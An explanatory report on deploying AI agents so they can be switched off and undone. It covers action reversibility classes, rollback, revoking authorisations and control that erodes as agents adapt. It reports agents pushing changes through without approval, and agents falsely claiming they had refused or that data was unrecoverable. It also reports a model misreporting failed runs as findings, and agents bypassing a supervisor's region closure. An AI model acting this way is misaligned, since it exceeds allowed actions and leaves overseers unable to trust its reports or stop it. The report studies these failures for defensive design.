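# Reversible and composable AI agent deployments under deep uncertainty

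## AI agents, deployments and deep uncertainty

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. Companies and public bodies now use agents for work such as answering customers, writing and running code, and keeping records up to date. Nobody can reliably predict how these agents will behave in a year, or how different next year's agents will be. One piece of advice is to deploy agents reversibly and composably. Reversible means, roughly, that an organisation can switch an agent off and carry on working. Composable means that it can add, remove or replace one part of the system without rebuilding the rest. Deploying agents this way costs money, and the case for it depends on a claim about uncertainty that is easy to state imprecisely.

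### From model to deployment

The model at the centre of an agent is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The agent acts through tool calls, which are model outputs in a fixed format that name a software function and supply its inputs. The model cannot run the function itself, so an ordinary program reads the call and runs the function.

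A shop might use an agent to handle complaints. The wrapper program gives the model a customer's email and a list of available functions, including one that looks up an order and another that issues a refund. The model produces a request to look up order 4417. The wrapper runs the lookup, using a password that the shop has stored there, and adds the result to the model's input text. Next, the model produces a request to refund £60, and the wrapper passes it to the payment system, which sends the money. The loop continues until the model produces a closing reply to the customer, possibly without any employee having read any of the exchange.

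Real agents have more functions. OpenAI advertises that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and install software. Anthropic says on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model, one of its most capable, can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents during that work.

What an agent can do in an organisation depends on its deployment, which consists of the agent and the permissions, connections, people and work process around it. A second shop might run the same model without the refund function, so that the agent only drafts replies for a clerk to send. At worst, the second shop could send some rude emails, while the first could lose money from its bank account. The people matter as much as the permissions. If the clerks who used to judge refunds have left, the first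 shop depends on its agent to do so, and no software setting records that dependence.

Suppliers also control part of the deployment, and can send some requests to a different model from the one the customer bought. In most applications, when Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2, the company automatically routes it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

### What makes uncertainty deep

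The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. He used "risk" for unknowns whose odds people can calculate. For example, a casino does not know where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and can use them to budget over a year.

A milder kind of ignorance is not knowing a single number, such as how often an agent misreads invoices. A firm can estimate this rate by checking a sample. If it checks 400 typical invoices and finds 20 errors, it can conclude that the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. If it checked 10,000 and found the same share of errors, the range would narrow to between about 4.6% and 5.4%. Standard statistics can predict how much more precise the estimate will become as the firm checks more invoices.

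Deep uncertainty is different in kind. The standard definition comes from Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, writing for the RAND Corporation in 2003, and Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, adopt it. A situation is deeply uncertain when the experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- which model correctly describes how the parts of the system affect each other;
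- which probability distributions to put on the key variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

For AI agents, most of the uncertainty is about how actions lead to outcomes and how likely those outcomes are. People also disagree about how to value the outcomes. For example, a finance director and a complaints clerk may rank a faster but less forgiving service quite differently.

The Channel Tunnel illustrates the difference between leaving a mechanism out of a forecast and lacking a number. Marchau and colleagues recount that most studies forecasting its passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not carried the predicted number of passengers. A bigger survey of travellers in the 1980s would have made the forecasts more precise but not corrected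 them, because they would still have left out these mechanisms.

Marchau and colleagues define four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, the past is a good enough guide to the future, as with the post. At level 2, there are several possible outcomes with usable probabilities, as for a casino or a shopper choosing a supermarket queue. At level 3, people can list a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, so they take precautions such as leaving an umbrella in the car. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where either there are many plausible futures and many candidate models of the system (4a), or people know only that they do not know (4b).

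### Choosing a plan without trusted odds

The textbook way to choose between plans is to maximise expected value. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each plan, and chooses the plan with the highest total. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that the decision-maker must first have listed every action worth considering and every contingency that matters, specified the consequence of each action under each contingency, and formed beliefs precise enough to give each contingency a single probability.

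Robust decision making aims to find plans that do tolerably well across many plausible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. A toy example shows the difference. An insurer is choosing how to use an agent for claims. The figures are invented and show millions of pounds gained or lost compared with using no agent.

| Plan | Agents stay reliable | Agents fail in unforeseen ways |
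|---|---|---|
| Hand over all claims and disband the team | +10 | −10 |
| Agent does most claims, team stays in practice | +6 | −1 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 |

If the "reliable" future has probability *p*, the full handover is worth 20*p* − 10 on average and the mixed plan 7*p* − 1. The handover is therefore best if *p* is above roughly 69%, the mixed plan is best between 14% and 69%, and doing without is best below 14%. If the insurer's advisers put *p* anywhere from 50% to 90% and none can refute the others, the expected-value rule doesn't settle whether to choose the full handover or the mixed plan.

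One robust alternative uses regret, the gap between what a plan delivers in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have delivered. The handover's regret is 0 if agents stay reliable and 10 if they fail. Doing without agents has a regret of 10 if they stay reliable and 0 if they fail, and the mixed plan has regrets of 4 and 1. The mixed plan is never the worst choice, and its largest regret is 4, compared with 10 for each of the others, so an insurer that cannot settle on *p* has a decent reason to pick it.

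Defenders of expected value can use the same table to make a good reply. Suppose keeping up the claims team's skills costs 4 million more than the insurer thought in either future. The middle row becomes +2 and −5. The mixed plan still has the smallest maximum regret (8 against 10), but no value of *p* gives it the best expected value. An insurer following the regret rule would therefore choose a plan that no consistent set of beliefs could justify on average. Whether robustness is worth having depends on what the fallback costs.

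Researchers also disagree about whether to withhold probabilities. Marchau and colleagues report that, in climate policy, some researchers think the science cannot support reliable probability distributions, while others answer that if experts don't give odds, less informed people will make up their own. Lempert (2025) sides with the sceptics in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep.

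In practice, much of the benefit comes from starting with a plan and working out which conditions would make it fail. Helgeson describes a stylised study of Boston's water supply that began with an existing plan (leave the reservoirs as they are) and a standard for it to meet (a 95% chance of satisfying all demand in any year). The analysts then found the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the plan would miss the standard. Climate scientists could then judge whether the future climate would fall within that range, without forecasting the region's weather in detail. A drawback is that the method puts slightly bad years and catastrophic ones in the same category, "too dry". The insurer could likewise work out how many days without the agent it would take before claims handlers missed their legal deadlines.

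This analysis is more than many decisions need. Marchau and colleagues say it tends to be worth the effort when the uncertainty is deep, the decision-maker has many options, and the system is too complex for expert intuition. The decision to deploy an agent that sorts one office's incoming mail probably meets none of these conditions.

### Why AI agents qualify

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measure of how well agents do paid work. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its output with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as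 good as the professional's, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of the freelance jobs it was tested on. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's launch announcement of November 9, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), gave a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%. A manager who based a two-year plan on the autumn 2025 figure would have been off by a factor of sixteen after thirteen months.

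The uncertainty is deep because nobody has a dependable model of how an agent's score translates into performance in a particular workplace. Rapid progress alone wouldn't make it deep, since a fast, smooth trend would be easy to plan around. Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded their work as it would an employee's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. Epoch did partly hand over the making of basic charts to AI. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and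 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the employee standard.

In the same month, one model matched professionals on four in ten freelance projects and fell short of the standard at a small research organisation. These results can both be right, because the index excludes projects that require interaction with people and is based on finished products. It therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would perform when its work depends on a chain of colleagues and databases. An insurer can't use either result to predict how well an agent would do in its own business. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of the model in the newsletter One Useful Thing, notes that the model's weaknesses are also harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

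Events outside the technology also add uncertainty. According to The Decoder, the US government restricted access to an earlier model, Fable 5, when the index's evaluators had tested it on only 218 of the 240 projects. Anthropic has since restored access. Even a thorough accuracy test would not have helped a customer predict that interruption.

Testing does reduce some of these uncertainties. A firm can measure the error rate and cost per job of a fixed version of an agent on a fixed kind of task, but it has to pay for proper checking. When the index's evaluators used AI judges instead of people, the judges overstated one model's score almost threefold. Even with good tests, it takes many trials to measure how often rare failures occur. If an agent completes 300 trials without a serious mistake, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious mistakes is below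 about 1%. In a department with 50,000 cases a month, a rate just under 1% could still mean about 500 serious mistakes a month.

Testing does little to reduce other uncertainties. A trial of today's version can't show what the supplier will release in the spring, what a government will restrict, or how staff will change their habits once the agent has been right for six months. Marchau and colleagues hold that gathering more information cannot sufficiently reduce uncertainty this deep, and that planners should monitor and adapt, for instance by deciding in advance which observations will trigger which changes. For agents, this is slightly too pessimistic, because some of the answers do arrive, but only after the organisation has had to choose.

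An option is the right, without the obligation, to do something later. For example, an insurer that keeps its claims staff practised at handling claims has the option to go back to human handling. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known, and economists have formal models to calculate it.

The case for reversible deployment therefore depends on three questions. What counts as a clean switch-off, given that stopping a program does not recall the refunds it has issued or do the work it would have done tomorrow? How much does an organisation lose or spend in total between deciding to withdraw an agent and restoring acceptable service? And does reversibility let an organisation use agents now and decide later how far to rely on them, or does the chance to go back fade while it is still deciding?

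## Undoing a single action

A shop that switches off its complaints agent still has to deal with what the agent did that morning. If the agent changed a customer's address in the shop's records, a clerk can type the old one back in. This is restoration, which returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. If the agent charged a customer twice, the shop can refund the second payment, but the customer has gone without the money for a few days and may have paid an overdraft fee. The refund is compensation, a later action that offsets an earlier one but leaves some difference behind. People call both "undoing", which is unhelpful when an organisation is deciding what an agent may do without asking.

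### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either before the action or through a version history;
- the actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent can undo a change of address if the shop keeps the old address and the agent's login allows it to edit the record. A log entry that only reads "address changed at 10:42" isn't enough, because it doesn't contain the old address. And if a courier has already left with a parcel for the new address, correcting the record won't bring the parcel back.

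Restoring a record to its old value can also leave something else changed. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents in a simulated IT department where a board had to approve certain changes before they went ahead. Agents from every model family in the study sometimes pushed a change through without approval. An administrator could reset the status field in seconds, but the change would still have gone ahead without authorisation. Khurdi distinguishes this from damage the tools cannot undo, such as a deletion or a message sent outside. One model family generated text claiming to have refused, although the database showed that the change had gone through. Decisions about what to undo should therefore be based on a comparison of the data before and after, not on the agent's account.

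### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. The examples below are tools they tested. Several belong to Git, the program most programmers use to keep the history of their code.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as nothing outside changed | Looking up rows in a database | Act freely |
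| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three requirements met | Saving a set of changes to a project's history in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the changes selected for the next save in Git | Ask every time |
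| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation exists | Running a general command that can change or delete database rows | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect. A tool the system does not recognise goes into R4. An organisation can move some actions down the scale by preparing for them. If it saves a copy of a private file before each edit and confirms that the save worked, the edit counts as R1. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because an outsider has already received the information.

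Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers. Each server is a program that offers a set of related tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). By this count, about a fifth of all the tools are irreversible, as are 57% of the 203 tools that change anything.

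These labels are drafts, and the check on them was weak. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of those ratings matched the original labels, while 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six put it in a more reversible one. The biggest disagreement was about R1, the restorable class. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts in that class, and the review kept only one of them there.

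We can't tell from this which set of labels is right, because the reviewer was a coauthor who had seen the AI's suggestions. But the disagreements were partly about whether to count outsiders who might have noticed a change and who could carry out the recovery. A general list of tools can't settle either point, because the answers differ between organisations.

Such classes might reduce the number of approvals people have to give, because an agent could make restorable changes freely and stop only for the rest. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of 2,158 runs in which an agent based on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did simulated tasks in areas such as banking, retail and office work. They counted the calls at which each policy would have stopped to ask a person, without rerunning the agent.

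Using the classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the policy based on the classes would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple policy based on whether a call reads or writes. Both come to about 1.6 requests per run. Simulated backups of private files, which move some edits into R1, removed one request.

The classes did better against attacks. In the other 949 runs, the agent read material containing planted hostile instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The class-based policy would have stopped to ask a person at all 29, compared with 18 for the simple policy. All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page fetch as a way for data to leak. Nobody knows whether a person would then have refused, because the recordings contain no such decisions.

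### When undoing erases a colleague's work

Even with a perfect backup, an agent's mistake can be hard to undo because colleagues keep working after it. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, followed in some trials by a colleague's edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

Restoring the saved copy of the whole file recovered the original text exactly. But if a colleague had since changed another paragraph, it also erased that change, in all four versions of the file tested. A more cautious rule restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since. This protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change. It worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when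 they were on the same line.

In Git, a saved set of changes is called a commit, and one standard way to undo a commit is to move the history back by one. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge.

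The most awkward case came from SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an engineer who checked the undo by comparing the database before and after would have concluded that it had worked.

The general database command was more recoverable than its R4 label suggests. The database's rollback command could not undo the change because the tool had already committed it. But when Waghmare and Sufi had saved the old value beforehand, they could write it back without disturbing a colleague's change to another row. They made this reverse update conditional, so it did nothing if a colleague had changed the same row.

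Even closing a browser tab was reversible in some cases and not in others. In the tested versions, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

Each of these tests used only two or four versions of a case, and Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undoing fails in practice. They do suggest a better way to test an undo procedure, in which someone makes a legitimate change after the agent's mistake and before the undo, then checks that the change survived.

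### The agent's memory and the world outside

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of state. The epistemic state is the information the agent has built up for its own use, mainly the text that the wrapper program feeds to the model. Whoever runs the wrapper can always roll this back by cutting the text off at an earlier point. The world state is what the agent's actions have changed outside, and whether anyone can roll that back depends on the action. If the shop deleted the last few entries from its agent's text, the model would continue with no trace of having requested a £60 refund, but the customer would still have the money.

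Zhai and colleagues divide actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those for which compensation is impossible or too expensive. They prove that if an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and only compensation is available, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The result is still useful for deciding what to improve, since a better model will not make sent emails easier to recall, but adding a cancellation function to a booking system will make bookings easier to undo.

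Engineers often recover a failed program from a checkpoint, a saved copy of selected parts of a running system. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that even a checkpoint covering every process in an agent system does not generally restore payment systems, mailboxes or remote services. Engineers can extend the checkpoint to whatever they control. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's text and working environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt that a plain rollback would discard.

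Rolling back only the agent can make matters worse. Suppose the shop restores its agent from a checkpoint taken just before the refund. The model's input now contains no sign that the refund happened, so the model may request it again. Payment services commonly try to catch repeated requests, but in the *ACRFence* (2026) experiments, the restored agents made calls that differed from their earlier ones, and duplicate detection missed them. If that happened here, the shop would have paid out £120.

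A better procedure combines the checkpoint with a record of the agent's external actions and a compensating action for each one. The idea comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction made of smaller steps, each with its own compensating step. If an agent booking a conference trip reserves a flight and a hotel and then finds that the conference is full, the system cancels the hotel and the flight and pays any fees.

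*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recent recovery systems for agents, including Planarian, which takes a snapshot of local state, records compensating actions for changes made elsewhere, and runs those actions on rollback. Planarian depends on those actions existing and succeeding. None of the systems compared removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services.

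Zhai and colleagues tested how far back an agent should go when the user changes a request partway through a task. In one of their simulated tasks, planning an event, an agent might send out a proposal for an indoor dinner and then learn that the user wanted an outdoor barbecue. Their method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for what came after, and replans from there. Across 1,008 runs in total, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for compensating for every action and starting again. It discarded 0.78 steps of work per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

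That comparison somewhat favors the method, because the user always changed their mind right after the action that the change contradicted, when there was little to undo. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the model, the method wasted 2.1 steps when the change came after all the hard-to-undo actions, compared with 7.67 for starting again.

Research on agents has mostly neglected this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and retain memory over long periods, found any kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. The survey also recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the shop discovers that its returns policy file was wrong for a week, it can then find the refunds based on that file without checking every refund.

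### An email, a payment and a public post

Researchers disagree about how to classify sending an email, one of the most common things an office agent does. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put delivering content to outsiders in class R4. *POLAR* (2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, compensation loses a fraction for whatever it fails to fix, and an external side effect scores 0.

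People disagree about whether a sent email can be undone mostly because they have different emails in mind. A quick correction to a wrong meeting time leaves the recipient mildly annoyed, but if the agent sent one customer's medical history to another, a correction can't undo what the recipient has read. Permission to send email allows both mistakes, so it is safer to classify the tool by the worse case and make exceptions for narrow uses, such as appointment reminders from a fixed template. An "undo send" button avoids the problem by holding the message for a few seconds. Cancelling the message during that time truly restores the earlier state, because no outsider has seen it.

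Submitting an online form is similarly hard to undo, because once the form has arrived, the sender usually needs the recipient's help to remove it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

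How easily a payment can be reversed depends on which way the money moved. If the agent overcharges a customer, the shop can send the money back on its own authority and at a known cost, which fits R2. But Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund function does not show that all the consequences are bounded. For example, the overcharge may have caused the customer to miss a rent payment. If the agent instead refunds the wrong person, the shop has to ask for the money back and may need help from a bank or a court, which makes the action R3 at best. Capping refunds at £100 would make this mistake much cheaper but would not change its class.

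Deleting a public post does not remove what people learned or copied from it. During a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. Taking the package down could not remove those copies. A post that was up for ten seconds on an account with few followers has probably done no harm, but the shop can rarely prove that nobody saw it, so it cannot claim to have restored anything.

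### Counting irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues propose measuring an agent's room for correction by its reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. If the shop's agent has five tools, which look up orders, read the returns policy, save drafts, send emails and issue refunds, the first three qualify and the ratio is 0.6. The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent starts work, but it is also easy to inflate, because five more lookup tools would raise it to 0.8 without making any refund easier to recover.

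They infer that an agent with ratio *ρ* that takes *n* actions will, on average, take at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. For the shop's agent, that would be 40 in every 100. But this estimate assumes that the agent uses all its tools about equally often, so it would be far too high for an agent that reads ten records for every email it sends. It also counts emails and refunds that nobody will ever want to undo.

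Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' programs made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

The figure is the best available, but it is rough. Claude labelled each call in isolation, and the researchers could not tell whether some of the actions were real or simulated. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly, and sampling by call gives such long jobs extra weight. The figure also depends on the definition, and would have been even lower under Zhai and colleagues' classes, which would count the email to a customer as compensable.

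A more serious problem is that the proportion of actions that are irreversible doesn't measure their share of the harm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 80 are irreversible, and gets 1% of each kind wrong. A reversible mistake costs £2 to fix and an irreversible one costs £5,000 (these figures are invented). Each month, the firm should expect about 99 reversible mistakes costing roughly £200 in total, and an average of 0.8 irreversible ones costing £4,000. Irreversible actions are 0.8% of all actions but cause about 95% of the expected loss. Anthropic itself cautions that reassuring averages can hide risky deployments.

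A small share of actions can still be a large number. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its internal agents made in August 2026. That is over 21,000 blocked actions, though not all of them were necessarily irreversible.

Looking at calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over a sequence. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts how a coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 records from an investor's database after eight days of mostly good work, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Huang argues that each operation looked plausible, but nothing checked their combined effect. The order of actions also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an irreversible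 action early in a job limits the corrections available later, so its full effect includes everything that follows from it. For example, if an AI travel agent first books a non-refundable flight to the wrong city, every hotel it books afterwards will be wrong too.

*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent may go ahead, treats severity and reversibility separately. It multiplies the estimated probability of an error by its estimated severity, which depends on factors such as the amount of money and the number of records involved. Reversibility determines which precautions are available. The agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, but a person may have to approve an irreversible one.

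A firm that has identified its few dangerous actions can't rely on a quick test of them, because rare failures take many trials to measure. Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage every time. Among the 13 pairings of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run did no damage 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 pushed the unapproved change through in 5 of 32 runs. If that is its true rate, a firm that tried the task five times would miss the failure about 43% of the time, and it would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

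## Switching off a whole deployment

Suppose an insurer's agent only labels incoming claims, and the insurer can undo any label in seconds. After two years, the payment system and the fraud team's weekly report rely on the labels, and the clerks who used to sort claims have left, so the insurer can't remove the agent without finding someone who knows how to sort claims. A shop's newsletter agent is the opposite case. It sends 20,000 emails a month that nobody can recall, but the shop could switch it off this afternoon and lose only a newsletter.

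How hard an agent is to remove depends on its place in the organisation as well as on its actions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents and found that what people could stop or undo depended critically on how much work the agent did between points of human involvement, and not only on the model. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot pestered a journalist with declarations of love in 2023, the journalist could close the window. When Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, the people who lost the service had no session to close because they had never dealt with the agent. The incidents come from public databases that rely heavily on media reports, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

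### What people mean by an off switch

The phrase "off switch" covers at least five different things:

- halting the agent, so that it starts nothing new;
- undoing its past effects, by restoration or compensation;
- revoking its access, so that nothing can go on acting with its permissions;
- keeping the work going without it;
- restarting it safely.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines "interruptibility" as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. This is a sensible goal, but a deployment can meet one part of it and fail another, so an organisation needs to test each part separately.

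To halt a deployment, an operator can stop the wrapper program that runs the tool calls, whatever the model produces, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). But in *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents and found none whose stop controls reliably stopped all work.

An agent may also be halfway through a job when it is switched off. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of an agent turned off after sending only two invitations to a five-person meeting. The paper suggests that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that designers must also decide whether an interrupted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step. The better choice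 depends on the job. A shop would probably want its agent to finish recording a refund it has already paid, but to abandon a bulk deletion immediately.

Revoking an agent's access takes more than disabling its password. Suppose the shop's agent has scheduled 30 refunds for midnight with a payment provider. The shop cancels the task and gets a confirmation, disables the agent's password, and sees the program close. The refunds may still go out, because the provider accepted them earlier and does not check the password again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes such a case and proposes a two-step remedy. First, a central record retires the agent's authorisation, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Then each service that carries out actions puts up a "fence", which rejects anything that still relies on the retired authorisation.

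In the tests, an action that the agent had already scheduled still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the run that only retired the authorisation. When fences were in place, the services rejected the action, even after a restart. The tests involved no real outside providers, so they show that the logic works but not that payment companies would cooperate.

Zhu and Wang's procedure has three possible results: the authorisation can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a provider offers no way to check, block or expire pending work, the result stays "nobody can tell", however long the shop waits. The procedure also avoids shutting down too much. If another agent sends emails for both the complaints desk and the warehouse, it can keep working for the warehouse under a separate authorisation. Even a successful result doesn't show that anyone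 has reversed the wrong refunds or answered the remaining complaints.

Somebody still has to answer those complaints, so there must be a fallback process for doing the work when the agent is off. For the shop, this means having clerks with enough time, system access and recent practice. Sometimes the fallback has to start before the agent stops. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where trained operators follow a set shutdown order because an abrupt stop can cause a dangerous release. Similarly, human dispatchers would need to take over from an agent that assigns ambulances before anyone turns it off.

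A restart can bring back the original fault or create new ones. For example, an agent restored from an old checkpoint might request the same refund a second time.

A switch-off is clean if the agent's effects cease and the work it was doing continues at an acceptable level. The organisation has to halt the agent, revoke its access, including any authority it has passed to other agents or scheduled tasks, and have a fallback process for the work. Staff also have to finish or cancel half-done jobs, because people invited to an abandoned meeting, for example, may still turn up. They don't have to undo everything the agent did, which would be impossible once it had sent a single email.

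Stopping an agent's effects doesn't require a safe restart, but having one influences whether anyone will use the switch. If restarting takes three months, a manager who switches the agent off on a suspicion has in effect withdrawn it. An organisation can make all these requirements testable by setting numerical targets. The shop might require that no refund goes out more than five minutes after the stop, clerks answer 80% of complaints within two days and settle every half-done job within a week, and a restart takes no more than a day once someone has fixed the fault.

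### When a control works but no longer controls anything

A switch-off that passes these tests may fail them months later, even if nobody has changed the controls. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) illustrates this with a group of agents that runs deliveries. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a human supervisor can stop deliveries to a region by withholding routes into it, while deliveries elsewhere continue.

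The agents then get better at their jobs, as the checkers keep verified routes for reuse and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker uses a repaired link to send a dispatcher a stored route, and a vehicle enters. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer keeps vehicles out. The problem shows up only when the supervisor tries to close a region, because every agent has stayed within its role, more deliveries are getting through, and routine deliveries all comply with the rules.

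A single agent could cause the same trouble. If the shop removes its agent's refund function after the agent has learned to settle complaints with store credit, the shop will keep giving money away.

Han and Boyle's solution is a dispatch gate. The interface that sends out vehicles accepts only requests that carry a current authorisation for that region. They distinguish what created an ability (here, fresh routes) from what now sustains it (stored routes and repaired links) and what permits its effects (the authority to dispatch). Learning made fresh routes unnecessary, but better planning alone can't produce a current authorisation.

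Han and Boyle also give a precise condition for keeping control. The organisation sets a risk ceiling *ε* and a service floor *u*. For each intervention *J* that the supervisor has the authority to make, Risk(*J*) is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens within a fixed period, across a stated list of ways the agents might adapt. Service(*J*) is the amount of useful work that continues. An intervention is feasible if Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*. A system stays reversible, in their sense, if at least one feasible intervention exists at every stage of its growth. This kind of reversibility concerns what the system can do next, so it does not bring back a vehicle that has already entered the region.

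The invented figures below use a risk ceiling of 1% and a service floor of 80% of deliveries to other regions.

| Intervention | Risk that a vehicle enters the closed region | Other deliveries that continue | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 40% | 95% | No |
| Close the nearest depot, after they learn | 0.5% | 50% | No |
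| Use the dispatch gate, after they learn | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The revocability frontier is Han and Boyle's term for the lowest risk available at each level of service. Without the gate, a supervisor who wants to keep at least 80% of deliveries after the agents have learned must accept a 40% risk, and can reduce it to 0.5% only by giving up half the deliveries. With the gate, the supervisor can keep 90% of deliveries at a 0.5% risk.

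The organisation needs the gate in place before the old control stops working. Han and Boyle call this changeover a control handoff. The organisation tests that the gate blocks prohibited deliveries and lets required ones through, gives the supervisor the right to use it, and carries over any closures already in force. It retires the old control only when the switch will leave no gap in coverage.

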